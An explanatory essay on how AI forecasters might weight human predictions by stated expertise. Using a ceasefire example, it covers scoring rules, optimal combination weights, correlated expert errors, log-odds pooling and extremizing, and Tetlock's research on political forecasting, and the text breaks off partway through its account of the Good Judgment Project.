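# Should AI Forecasters Weight Human Predictions by the Predictor's Stated Expertise?

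## What does it mean to weight a forecast by stated expertise?

Weighting a forecast means deciding how much it should influence the final answer when several forecasts of the same event disagree. One obvious way to set the weights is by stated expertise, which is any claim forecasters make about their own background or knowledge when they give a prediction, such as "professor of epidemiology", "former diplomat" or "I know this field well". AI systems now make forecasts, combine other people's and advise people on theirs. An AI forecaster, meaning a system that does any of these things, has to handle such claims in some way, even if it ignores them.

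Suppose an aid agency asks an AI for the chance that two countries at war will reach a ceasefire within six months. The agency will move supplies to the border if the AI puts the chance above 50%. The AI has three human forecasts. A woman who describes herself as a regional specialist says 70%. A man with no relevant degree or post says 40%, and a tournament organiser has scored his answers to a few hundred similar questions and found them unusually accurate. A crowd of 200 people averages 45%. The AI knows nothing about the woman beyond her description of herself, and it has to decide how much weight to give that description.

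### Four things that go by the name of expertise

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and where it would lead, and he wondered what "expert" could mean if that was so (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Part of the answer is that "expert" can refer to credentials, a high self-rating, a good reputation among colleagues or measured accuracy, and a person can have any of these without the others.

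A credential is a degree, job title, post or publication record that someone could in principle check. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) discusses how a layperson can choose between rival authorities, and he treats credentials as verdicts by other experts. He says a field's established members certify trainees who have mastered what those members consider its fundamental methods and facts. A doctorate is therefore good evidence of training and of some agreement with the trainers, but it may not be evidence of good prediction.

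A self-rating is a person's own estimate of how much they know. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of ways to find skilled forecasters, lists one such scale that runs from 1, "not at all expert", to 5, "extremely expert". The woman in the ceasefire case in effect rated herself highly by calling herself a "regional specialist". She named no university, employer or book that an AI could look up, so the phrase is only a self-rating, even though it sounds like a credential. If she had said she held a particular chair at a particular university, an AI with a search tool could have checked, but until it did, it would have only her word for that too.

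Esteem among peers is what colleagues think of a person. Goldman calls someone who has it a reputational expert, meaning someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not that belief is correct. Measured accuracy differs from esteem because it depends on what actually happened. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, one finds experts by reading résumés and skilled forecasters by scoring their predictions.

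Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, measured all four in 123 professionals in medicine, epidemiology, ecology and related fields, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. They recorded each person's years of experience, publications and highest qualification, which they scored from 0 for no tertiary qualification to 7 for a relevant PhD. After brief introductions, participants privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do. They then answered five to ten factual questions to which the organisers had the answers. These were test questions, which an organiser uses to measure people before deciding how far to rely on them.

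(A warning about vocabulary. Burgman and colleagues use "track record" for a person's professional history, publications included. Among forecasters it usually means a set of scored predictions on questions whose outcomes are known, and that is the sense it has from here on.)

Only the credential and the self-rating are *stated*: the predictor gives them along with the prediction, which takes no effort. Somebody has to ask colleagues to learn about esteem, and collect forecasts and wait for the outcomes to learn about accuracy. A claimed track record, such as "I called the last three wars correctly", is a self-rating until somebody finds the three forecasts and scores them.

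Besides titles, Goldman's layperson can consider the arguments each expert makes, how many other experts agree, what interests or biases each may have, and their past records. The arguments matter especially for an AI, because it can often check them. If the specialist mentions that envoys from both governments met last week, the AI can use that fact no matter who reported it. Giving her forecast 70% more weight because of her title is a separate step that involves no new information about the war. The two are easy to confuse because people who know a region well tend to offer both a title and some facts.

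A domain expert has professional or scholarly knowledge of the subject a question is about. Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert holds a large stock of true beliefs about the main questions of a field and can apply them to new ones. In the weaker sense, an expert thoroughly knows the evidence and what prominent people in the field make of it, even if the expert's own conclusions are largely wrong. Superforecasters earn the name through accuracy alone. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that first identified them, ranked thousands of volunteers after a season of roughly nine months and more than 100 questions. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, it selected the top 2%. Some people are both domain experts and superforecasters, but a superforecaster may know almost nothing about a question's subject, and a domain expert may never have made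 a forecast that anyone scored.

### What counts as a forecast, and how to score one

The forecast "There'll probably be a ceasefire" is too vague to score. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) states that an event forecast needs a question, a criterion for settling it, a date by which it will be settled, and a probability based only on information available beforehand. The criterion can be longer than the question. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a question about the price of gasoline in Nairobi in November 2019, and the text beneath it specifies the database, the fields to read and the hours of the week when the organisers would check.

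"Ceasefire" needs to be defined with the same care, including whether a three-day truce for a religious holiday counts and whether both governments must sign something. If the specialist is counting holiday truces and the man with the track record is not, their forecasts of 70% and 40% may not conflict, and the average of the two is not a forecast of either event. An AI should settle the definition before it considers anyone's credentials.

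Questions like this one mostly require what *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) calls judgmental forecasting, in which a person or an AI reasons from news, reports and past experience. Statistical forecasting uses numerical data and simulations, and this war has no long record of ceasefires to draw on.

The usual score for a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For the specialist's 70%:

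- if a ceasefire comes, (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09;
- if none comes, (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49.

Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time. Some studies, including Atanasov and Himmelstein's, double these figures, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and a constant 50% scores 0.5. A score of 0.3 is therefore poor on the first scale but respectable on the second, so it is worth checking which one a study uses. ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and AI forecasters, now shows its results as a Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) introduces. The index is one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage, so higher is better. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes an index of 70%.

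The error is squared so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect an average score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, since 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 90% to sound more authoritative, her expected score worsens to 0.25, the same as if she always reported 50%.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as his stated probabilities imply, so that about seven in ten of the events he gives 70% occur. Calibration is desirable, but as Xu and colleagues point out, a well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Suppose that wars of this type reach a ceasefire in one half-year out of ten. Someone who always answers 10% is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't distinguish a war that is about to stop from one that will go on for years. He would also average a Brier score of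 0.09, which looks excellent if one ignores how easy the questions were.

For that reason organisers rarely compare raw scores. A common correction subtracts the average score of everyone who answered a question from the forecaster's score, then divides by the spread of those scores. Organisers also want many questions. If a ceasefire does come, the specialist will score 0.09 and the man with the track record 0.36, but we will learn very little from this about which of them to believe next time. Atanasov and Himmelstein define skill as consistently strong performance relative to others over many questions, because luck can account for most of the difference in scores over a few.

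### What a weight does

The simplest way to combine forecasts is a weighted average. Each forecast gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the combined forecast is the sum of each forecast times its weight. The weights below are only examples.

| How the AI sets the weights | Specialist (70%) | Track record (40%) | Crowd (45%) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each number | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 51.7% |
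| Equal weight for each person | 1/202 | 1/202 | 200/202 | 45.1% |
| More weight for stated expertise | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 59% |
| More weight for measured accuracy | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 47% |

The aid agency moves its supplies under two of these schemes and holds them back under the other two, although the predictions are the same in all four. The first two rows show that even equal weighting requires a decision about whom to include. The last row uses performance weighting, which sets weights by measured accuracy. Shifting 0.1 of weight between the specialist and the man with the track record changes the combined forecast by three percentage points. The best weights depend on how accurate each source is and how much their errors overlap.

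With two sources there is a handier way to write the same thing. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, start from the forecast already in hand, g, and move it some fraction λ of the way towards a new forecast, f:

combined forecast = g + λ(f − g)

If the AI starts from the crowd's 45% and gives the specialist a λ of 0.2, it arrives at 50%. With a λ of 0.4 it arrives at 55%. (Tiwari and colleagues allow λ to be negative as well, which makes sense for a source whose disagreements tend to point the wrong way.)

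This formula can also be used to detect weights that nobody wrote down. A language model that reads the three predictions in a prompt may never explicitly average them. But one can give it the crowd's 45% and an anonymous 70%, note its answer, and then repeat the test with the 70% labeled as coming from a "regional specialist". If the answer rises from 50% to 55%, the label has doubled the weight on the 70% forecast, from 0.2 to 0.4. Since only the label changed, the increase is due to stated expertise alone.

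### Three jobs for an AI forecaster

What the label ought to do depends partly on what the AI is there for.

The AI may be making its own forecast, with human predictions as one input. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of a prediction market that puts a 70% chance on an interest-rate cut by the Federal Reserve, while a language model that hasn't seen the market price estimates 55%. In the AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, several AI agents search the news separately and each produce a probability. A supervisor agent then identifies where they disagree and searches further to resolve the differences. Alur and colleagues also tried averaging the system's forecasts with market prices. The AI's own forecast is worth weighing against the specialist's, because the best AI forecasters now score close to professional human ones. Wilson (2026),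 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap between them in the summer 2026 contest was too small to tell from chance. But an AI that combines the two forecasts may count the same evidence twice. If the specialist formed her opinion from the newspapers that the AI has just read, her forecast adds less information than her title suggests.

The AI may instead be combining a panel's forecasts into one, with or without adding its own. The SAGE system of Benjamin and colleagues did this in an eight-month competition with 1,085 users and 398 questions. It pooled human forecasts with those of statistical models, weighted them by assessed skill and by how close to the resolution date they were made, and corrected for overconfidence. An AI in this role usually has many forecasts from each person, so as outcomes come in it can weight people by their measured accuracy instead of their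 stated expertise. Other designs apply the weighting before anyone makes a forecast, since inviting only senior people gives everyone else a weight of zero. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), for example, proposes small panels of senior experts, with an AI helping to synthesise their reasoning into a consensus.

The remaining job is advising a user, who may be the one claiming expertise. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language-model assistant to consult as they wished. Some had an assistant built to give good forecasting advice, others had one built to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often such events happen in general), and a control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Participants always made the final forecast themselves. If the ceasefire specialist tells an AI, "I work on this region and I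 think it's 70%", she presumably wants to know what is wrong with her estimate. An AI that moves towards 70% because of her title is repeating her own opinion, which she may mistake for independent confirmation. In the other two jobs, giving stated expertise too much weight makes one answer worse, but here it can also make the user more confident in a mistake.

### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers can test whether titles deserve any weight, and most of the tests come from three settings. In forecasting tournaments, organisers put the same questions to hundreds or thousands of people and score every answer. The best known are the four that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015, with questions on elections, pandemics, negotiations and economic shocks. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.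 A contract that pays a dollar and trades at 45 cents implies a chance of about 45%. Traders don't need to state a profession, and their influence depends on the money they stake. In structured expert elicitation, a facilitator collects private numerical estimates from domain experts, lets them compare and discuss, and then asks each for a second private estimate. Burgman and colleagues used this method in their workshops, and *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes its use with 76 participants on questions about the Great Barrier Reef.

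## What weight would a known expert deserve?

The weights in the ceasefire table were only examples. To see what good weights would look like, suppose the AI knows exactly how accurate each forecaster is, so it doesn't need their titles. It still has to allow for overlap in their errors, because experts in the same field often make the same mistakes.

### Two forecasters

The econometrician Clive Granger and his co-author John Bates solved the problem for two forecasters in 1969, in an article that opened up a new field, as Wallis recounts in *Combining Forecasts* (2011). Suppose two people each predict a quantity, such as the number of trucks that will cross a border next month, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let s1 and s2 be the typical sizes of their errors (the standard deviations), and let r be their error correlation, which measures how far they are wrong in the same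 direction on the same questions. An r of 0 means that one person's error gives no hint of the other's, and an r of 1 means that the two errors always rise and fall together. If the first forecaster gets weight w and the second gets the rest, the average squared error of the combined forecast is

V = w²·s1² + (1 − w)²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point, which is the best weight for the first forecaster:

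w1 = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

If an expert has s1 = 1, a layperson has s2 = 1.5, and their errors are unrelated, the expert's best weight is 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. The layperson deserves the other 0.31, even though their errors are typically 1.5 times as large. The expert alone has an average squared error of 1, a plain average of the two has 0.81, and the best combination has 0.69. Adding the worse forecaster helps because the two errors partly cancel.

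The formula also works for probabilities if s measures the distance from the best probability anyone could have given on all the evidence, rather than from the eventual outcome of 0 or 1. The luck in the outcome affects every forecaster equally and cancels out of the weights. In the ceasefire case without the crowd, if the regional specialist is more accurate, with s = 1 to the man's 1.5, combining her 70% with his 40% gives 61%. If the values of s are reversed, the result is 49%, and the aid agency does not move its supplies.

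Correlation changes the expert's weight a good deal:

| Error correlation between expert and layperson | Expert's best weight | Squared error at best weight | Squared error at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.95 | 1.41 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the layperson's weight is minus 0.24. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that this weight is negative whenever r exceeds the smaller s divided by the larger, here 0.67. The two people then share most of their errors, but the layperson's are larger. If the layperson's number is above the expert's, both are probably too high, and the best answer is below the expert's. The negative λ that Tiwari and colleagues allow has the same effect.

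### Five experts against five laypeople

A layperson who shares the expert's errors has little to add. The same is true of a second expert who shares the first one's. If n people have errors of the same size s, and every pair has the same correlation r, their plain average has an average squared error of

V = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The second term shrinks as more people join. The first doesn't, because averaging can't remove a mistake that everybody makes.

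Suppose that five experts have s = 1 and a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because they trained in the same departments and read the same reports. Five laypeople have s = 1.5 and a correlation of 0.2. The experts' average has a squared error of 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84. The laypeople's has 2.25 × (0.2 + 0.8/5) = 0.81, which is slightly better, although each expert is clearly better than each layperson. Larger groups widen the gap:

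| People in each group | Experts' average | Laypeople's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

If the two groups' errors are independent, the two-forecaster formula applies to the group averages. The five experts together deserve 0.81/(0.84 + 0.81), or 49% of the weight, and the combination has a squared error of 0.41. A plain average of all ten people does almost as well. An AI that knows everyone's accuracy but ignores the correlations would weight each person by 1/s². This gives the experts 69% of the weight and a squared error of 0.48, which is worse than the plain average, even though the plain average uses no information about anyone's accuracy.

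These results depend on the numbers chosen. If the laypeople's errors correlate at 0.6 because they have all watched the same news, their average has a squared error of 1.53 and the experts deserve 65% of the weight. If instead each expert's errors correlate at 0.2 with each layperson's, the experts' share stays at 49%, but the squared error of the combined forecast rises from 0.41 to 0.56.

One can also ask how many *independent* experts a panel is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of correlated sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits are remarkably low. For n equally accurate experts with the same correlation between every pair, the number is

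n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The five experts are worth 1.2 independent experts, and the five laypeople are worth 2.8 independent laypeople. As the panel size n grows, this equivalent number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so with a correlation of 0.8 no panel is worth more than 1.25 independent experts. An aid agency that pays for twenty such specialists therefore gets little more information than it would from one.

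Studies in several fields have found correlations between experts of around 0.8 or higher. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, collects results from earlier studies: 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. In another study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information. Their average correlation was 0.60, which by the formula makes them worth about 1.6 independent judges. But figures like these can overstate how much experts duplicate each other, because correlation between opinions partly reflects shared knowledge. Two people who both forecast perfectly would also agree perfectly. The formula should therefore use only the correlation between experts' errors.

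Broomell and Budescu also model why experts agree. Each expert takes a weighted average of some cues, such as medical tests or past stock prices, and adds some random error. Two experts agree more when the cues are correlated, when there are more cues, and when the experts weight them alike. They agree less when their random errors are larger. Training that makes experts more consistent, or teaches them all the same method, will therefore also make them agree more. The most accurate person left may therefore be the wrong one for an AI to ask next. Broomell and Budescu cite a 1978 analysis by Robin Hogarth in which a new expert helps more by lowering the group's average correlation than by having the best individual record.

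### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In practice the AI has to estimate s and r from past forecasts, and the estimates are often too rough to be worth using. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and reports a unanimous conclusion that simple combinations are hard to beat. In the M4 competition, a large contest between statistical forecasting methods, a plain average of several methods came third on yearly data. Economists call the success of simple combinations the forecast combination puzzle, since weights tuned to past accuracy ought to do better than weights that ignore it.

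Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, trace the puzzle to error in estimating the weights from limited data. Claeskens and colleagues work out what that error costs. When the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts it is applied to, it adds an amount to the squared error equal to

(variance of the estimated weight) × (variance of the gap between the two forecasts)

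With two forecasters, equal weighting is off by a fixed amount, the distance between the best weight and one half. An estimated weight that is right on average beats equal weighting only when its typical error is smaller than that distance.

For the expert with s = 1 and the layperson with s = 1.5, the best weight on the expert's forecast is 0.69, and the AI's estimate of that weight can typically miss by up to 0.19 and still do better than a plain average. If the two people's errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated, fewer than ten past questions are enough to estimate the weight that closely. If the second person has s = 1.1 instead, the best weight is 0.55, the estimate can miss by only 0.05, and the AI needs roughly a hundred past questions. Forecasts of yes-or-no events need far more, because their outcomes depend partly on luck.

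The same rule applies to a weight based on a title. Suppose two forecasters are nearly equal and the best weight for the professor is 0.55. An AI that gives her 0.7 because she is a professor is off by 0.15, while equal weighting is off by 0.05. The loss in accuracy grows with the square of the error in the weight, so deferring to the title loses nine times as much accuracy as ignoring it, even though the professor is the better forecaster.

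With more people there is more to estimate. The general formula, which Paul Newbold and Granger published in 1974, sets the weights from a table of every forecaster's error variance and every pair's covariance:

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1)

Here Σ is the table and 1 is a column of ones. If all the correlations are zero, each person's weight is proportional to 1/s². Ten people have ten variances and 45 correlations, and 200 people have 19,900 correlations. Smith and Wallis support the common advice to ignore the correlations when estimating weights, and Claeskens and colleagues agree that estimating them makes the weights less stable. But in the case of the five experts and five laypeople, ignoring only the correlations did more harm than ignoring the variances as well. A reasonable compromise is to estimate one correlation for each kind of forecaster, which needs far less data than estimating one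 for each pair of people.

Rough estimates may not be the only cause. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists several others from earlier work, including that conditions change, so weights that suited the past stop fitting, and that sometimes every available forecast is weak, which makes the best weights close to equal anyway. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) proves that, to a first approximation in large samples, estimating the weights adds no variability to the usual tests of accuracy, and that those tests can't distinguish estimated weights from equal ones. Rough estimates can still matter when data are scarce. With enough data, the estimated weights miss the best ones only slightly, and a small miss adds almost no error because the error curve is flat near its lowest point. An AI with a dozen scored questions per person doesn't have that much data.

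Equal weighting works poorly when forecasters differ greatly in skill. A plain average of two independent forecasters beats the better one alone only if the worse one's errors are less than 1.73 times as large. If the expert has s = 1 and the layperson s = 3, the plain average has a squared error of 2.5. The best weights, 0.9 for the expert and 0.1 for the layperson, reduce the squared error to 0.9. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that inaccurate forecasts in the pool can spoil a simple average.

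Estimated weights also beat a plain average when data are plentiful. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, paired AI forecasters on questions from ForecastBench and learned each pair's weights from roughly 500 to 1,500 questions with known outcomes, more than all but a few human forecasters have ever answered. On new questions, the learned combination did at least as well as both of its members in 96% of 1,121 pairs, compared with 66% for the plain average. The weights didn't have to add up to 1, so the method could also correct forecasts that ran too high or too low, but a control experiment indicated that such corrections don't generally explain the gains.

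Constraining the weights helps when there is less data. In *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone computed weights for professional forecasters of growth and inflation in the euro area. They found estimated weights workable even for a large panel, as long as every weight was positive and the weights summed to 1. These constraints rule out the extreme values that small samples produce, such as a weight of 3 for one economist and −2 for another. Roger Cooke's method for expert panels, which sets weights from answers to test questions, is also limited by a shortage of data.

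### Combining probabilities in log-odds

The methods so far have taken a weighted average of the forecasts themselves. Probabilities can also be combined in another way, which is easiest to justify with yes-or-no answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine the answers of several language models whose accuracies are known and whose errors are independent. With two possible answers, the best weight for each vote is ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is the voter's chance of being right. The mathematics is the same for people. An expert who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39 and a layperson who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the expert outvotes three laypeople who disagree with her but loses to four. If everyone is equally accurate, a simple majority is best.

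The log-odds of a probability a is ln(a/(1 − a)), so 50% has log-odds of 0, 70% has 0.85 and 99% has 4.6. To combine forecasts this way, an AI converts each to log-odds, takes the weighted average and converts the result back to a probability. For the specialist's 70% and the man's 40%, this gives 55.5% instead of 55%. The difference is larger for forecasts of 50% and 99%, where the ordinary average is 74.5% and the log-odds average is 91%, because this method gives confident forecasts more influence. A forecast of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds and overrides all the others, so an AI using this method has to cap extreme forecasts.

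Christian Genest and James Zidek, who surveyed the subject in 1986, thought the most compelling reason to average in log-odds was that the result is the same whether updating on new evidence comes before or after averaging. Suppose news arrives that is three times as likely if a ceasefire is coming as if it isn't. An AI that averages the 70% and 40% forecasts in log-odds gets 79% in either order. With ordinary averages, it gets 79% if it averages first and 77% if it updates first.

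A similar method restores the expert's extra weight when forecasts cover a whole range of outcomes. Wallis considers forecasters who each give a bell curve instead of a single number. Multiplying the curves together with equal weights, the equivalent of averaging log-odds, produces a combined forecast that weights each person's central estimate by the inverse of their stated variance. If the expert truthfully reports a standard deviation of 1 and the layperson 1.5, the expert again gets a weight of 0.69, without anyone checking credentials. But an expert who overstates her certainty gets more weight than she deserves.

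### When to push the average further

Suppose five people each start at 50% on an event, then see a clue that moves them to 70%. Their average forecast, 70%, is right if they all saw the same clue. But if each saw an independent clue, each clue should add 0.85 to the log-odds, and the five together give a probability of 98.6%. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the forecasts can determine which answer is correct.

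Moving an average further from 50% is called extremizing. The usual method multiplies the average log-odds by a number greater than 1. In the example, the right multiplier is 1 if everyone has the same information and 5 if everyone has different information. Real groups are somewhere in between. Satopää and colleagues (2016) model forecasters whose information partly overlaps, and in their model the right amount of extremizing depends on how diverse that information is. A panel of professors who have read the same intelligence summary needs little extremizing, while a group made up of a diplomat, a truck driver and a grain trader who each know something the others don't may need a lot.

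Peng and colleagues mention a further reason, from a 2014 paper by Jonathan Baron and others, which is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who should say 97% can err upwards by at most three points but downwards by many more, so random errors pull the average towards the middle. This happens even when everyone has the same information.

Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. Take the earlier base rate of one ceasefire in ten half-years, and suppose that two people with independent evidence both say 30%. Each has found reasons to triple the usual probability. Combining their evidence with the 10% base rate gives 62%. Doubling the average log-odds, which moves the forecast away from 50%, gives 16%. Extremizing should move the forecast away from the probability implied by what everybody already knew, which 50% only approximates.

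Wallis sets out the same idea for numerical forecasts. Suppose that five forecasters share one public estimate, that each also has a private one, and that all six estimates are independent and equally accurate. Each forecaster sensibly averages the two. When an AI averages the five forecasts, the public estimate gets half the weight, although it should get only a sixth. If a single estimate has an expected squared error of 1, the average has an error of 0.30, compared with the best possible 0.17. An AI that also knows the public estimate can correct this by taking 1.67 times the average forecast and subtracting 0.67 times the public estimate. Wallis reports that Christopher Crowe tested this kind of correction on professional economists' average growth forecasts for 38 countries, adjusting them for overuse of public information. The adjustment would have cut the typical error in 2007 and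 2008 by about 5%, a much smaller gain than in the idealised case.

Log-odds have a mixed record too. When Peng and colleagues paired AI forecasters, a plain average of the pair's log-odds did at least as well as both members 61% of the time, slightly less often than a plain average of their probabilities. Learned weights also worked better on probabilities than on log-odds.

### The forecast as evidence

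All of these rules combine forecasts as if they were measurements of the same thing. In 1974 the decision analyst Peter Morris proposed instead that the decision-maker treat an expert's forecast as data, like a reading from a thermometer that may run hot. The right response then depends on how the expert tends to forecast. Genest and Zidek's survey covers this Bayesian approach alongside the averaging rules.

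Suppose the AI puts the chance of a ceasefire at 30% before hearing from anyone, and a specialist then says 70%. The AI estimates how often she gives forecasts near 70% before wars that reach a ceasefire and before wars that don't. If the rates are 40% and 20%, her forecast is twice as likely when a ceasefire is coming, so the AI doubles its odds from 3:7 to 6:7, which is a 46% chance. If she says 70% about every war, her forecast is no evidence and the AI stays at 30%. An expert whose forecasts are always half what they should be is still very useful once the AI has learned to double them, whereas averaging them with other forecasts would leave her bias in the result.

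A second specialist now also says 70%. The AI has to estimate how likely that is given both the outcome and the first specialist's forecast. If the second specialist judges independently and is as informative as the first, the odds double again and the AI's forecast rises to 63%, but if he always repeats the first, it stays at 46%. The AI also has to avoid double-counting evidence from any reports that both it and the specialists have read.

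The averaging formulas are special cases of this method. If errors follow a bell curve and the AI begins with no opinion, the Bayesian answer uses the same weights as Bates and Granger's formula. If the AI does begin with an opinion, that opinion counts as one more forecast. For example, an AI whose own estimate has a typical error of 2 should give a lone expert with s = 1 and independent errors a weight of 0.8 rather than 1.

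The difficulty is finding the 40% and the 20%. The AI can calculate both figures for someone with hundreds of scored forecasts. But if a woman has sent one forecast and called herself a "regional specialist", it has to estimate them from the records of similar people. Her description matters because it helps determine who those people are.

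## Do credentialed experts predict world politics better?

Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known record of how well specialists have predicted world politics. It compares their predictions with what happened over almost 20 years.

### Tetlock's 284 experts

Tetlock's *Who is good?* describes his 284 participants as economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field, according to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's book. Most questions had three possible answers. For example, an expert might rate from 0 to 10 how likely a government was to lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Another question might be whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The project collected about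 29,000 predictions, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014).

The experts barely beat a rule that gives each of the three answers a probability of one third, though they clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they lost to the assumption that the recent past would continue, and by much more to statistical models.

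Having a doctorate made almost no difference to accuracy, and neither did years of experience or whether the question fell within the expert's own field. Tetlock used the word "dilettantes" for people who forecast outside their field. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb, found that these people also had PhDs, but in other areas. So a China specialist could forecast events in Brazil about as well as a Brazil specialist could. This is a reason not to give people extra weight because their title matches the question. However, the gap between experts and undergraduates suggests it would be a mistake to treat a professor like a random member of the public.

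Menand's *New Yorker* review, *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock as seeing no reason to think that distinguished specialists read emerging situations better than attentive newspaper readers. In his view, a little knowledge helps, but the benefit of more runs out quickly. According to a summary of Tetlock's book by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, specialists overestimated the chance of rare events by more than dilettantes did. This may be because someone who knows a region well can think of more ways for an unlikely event to happen there.

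Some readers took the results to be worse than they were. In March 2006 the Journal of Accountancy reported that the experts had done no better than dart-throwing monkeys on 82,361 questions. That number probably counts the probability of each possible answer separately. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues deny in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the book showed experts doing no better than the monkeys. The economist Bryan Caplan has also argued that Tetlock was too hard on experts. Random guessing is harder to beat here than it sounds, because whoever set the growth bands at 1.75% and 3.25% already knew roughly how fast economies grow, and a guesser who gives each band a one-third probability benefits from that knowledge.

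Accuracy did correlate with style of thinking. Using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who know one big idea and apply it everywhere, from "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and are readier to change their minds. Foxes were better calibrated and better at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. When events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by about 19%. For example, if an expert should have gone from 70% to 40%, a typical fox would have gone to about 52% and a typical hedgehog to about 64%.

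CXO Advisory reports a positive correlation between how overconfident forecasters were and how prominent they were in the media. Perhaps producers prefer guests who sound sure of themselves, or being on television makes people surer. Either way, an AI should be wary of treating "regular television commentator" as a credential. The problem is worse if the AI averages forecasts in log-odds, which gives confident forecasts more weight.

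Because of its design, Tetlock's study may have understated how well experts can predict. He promised anonymity to get wary professionals to take part, and there were no public winners or losers. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that the study wasn't designed to bring out people's best performance.

### A nuclear exception

Specialists did better on at least one topic. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022.

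Tetlock identified the nuclear experts by asking participants whether a good part of their career had involved the subject. In 1997 he also told them to claim this only if they had written about it. These statements of expertise are much like the ones an AI receives, and they were informative for the nuclear forecasts. The self-described nuclear experts had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. On borders, the self-described specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

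The nuclear result comes from only 15 experts across the two years. Of the countries on the lists, only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. If a few of those experts happened to be worried about Pakistan, that could account for much of the experts' lead. The researchers list small samples and rushed answers among the study's flaws.

### The Good Judgment Project

The tournament that IARPA launched in 2011 gave forecasters more reason to try hard. Five university-based research groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. IARPA chose the questions, so no group could pick ones that suited its methods. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the first two years from inside the Good Judgment Project, which won. Those years included 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January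 and 1 April 2012, and whether China would have a "significant" outbreak of bird flu, which IARPA defined as at least 20 infections and five casualties. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average.

Forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed. The project calculated Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 2. It averaged them over the days a question was open, then over questions. Forecasters received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second regardless of their accuracy, but leaderboards displayed the best scores.

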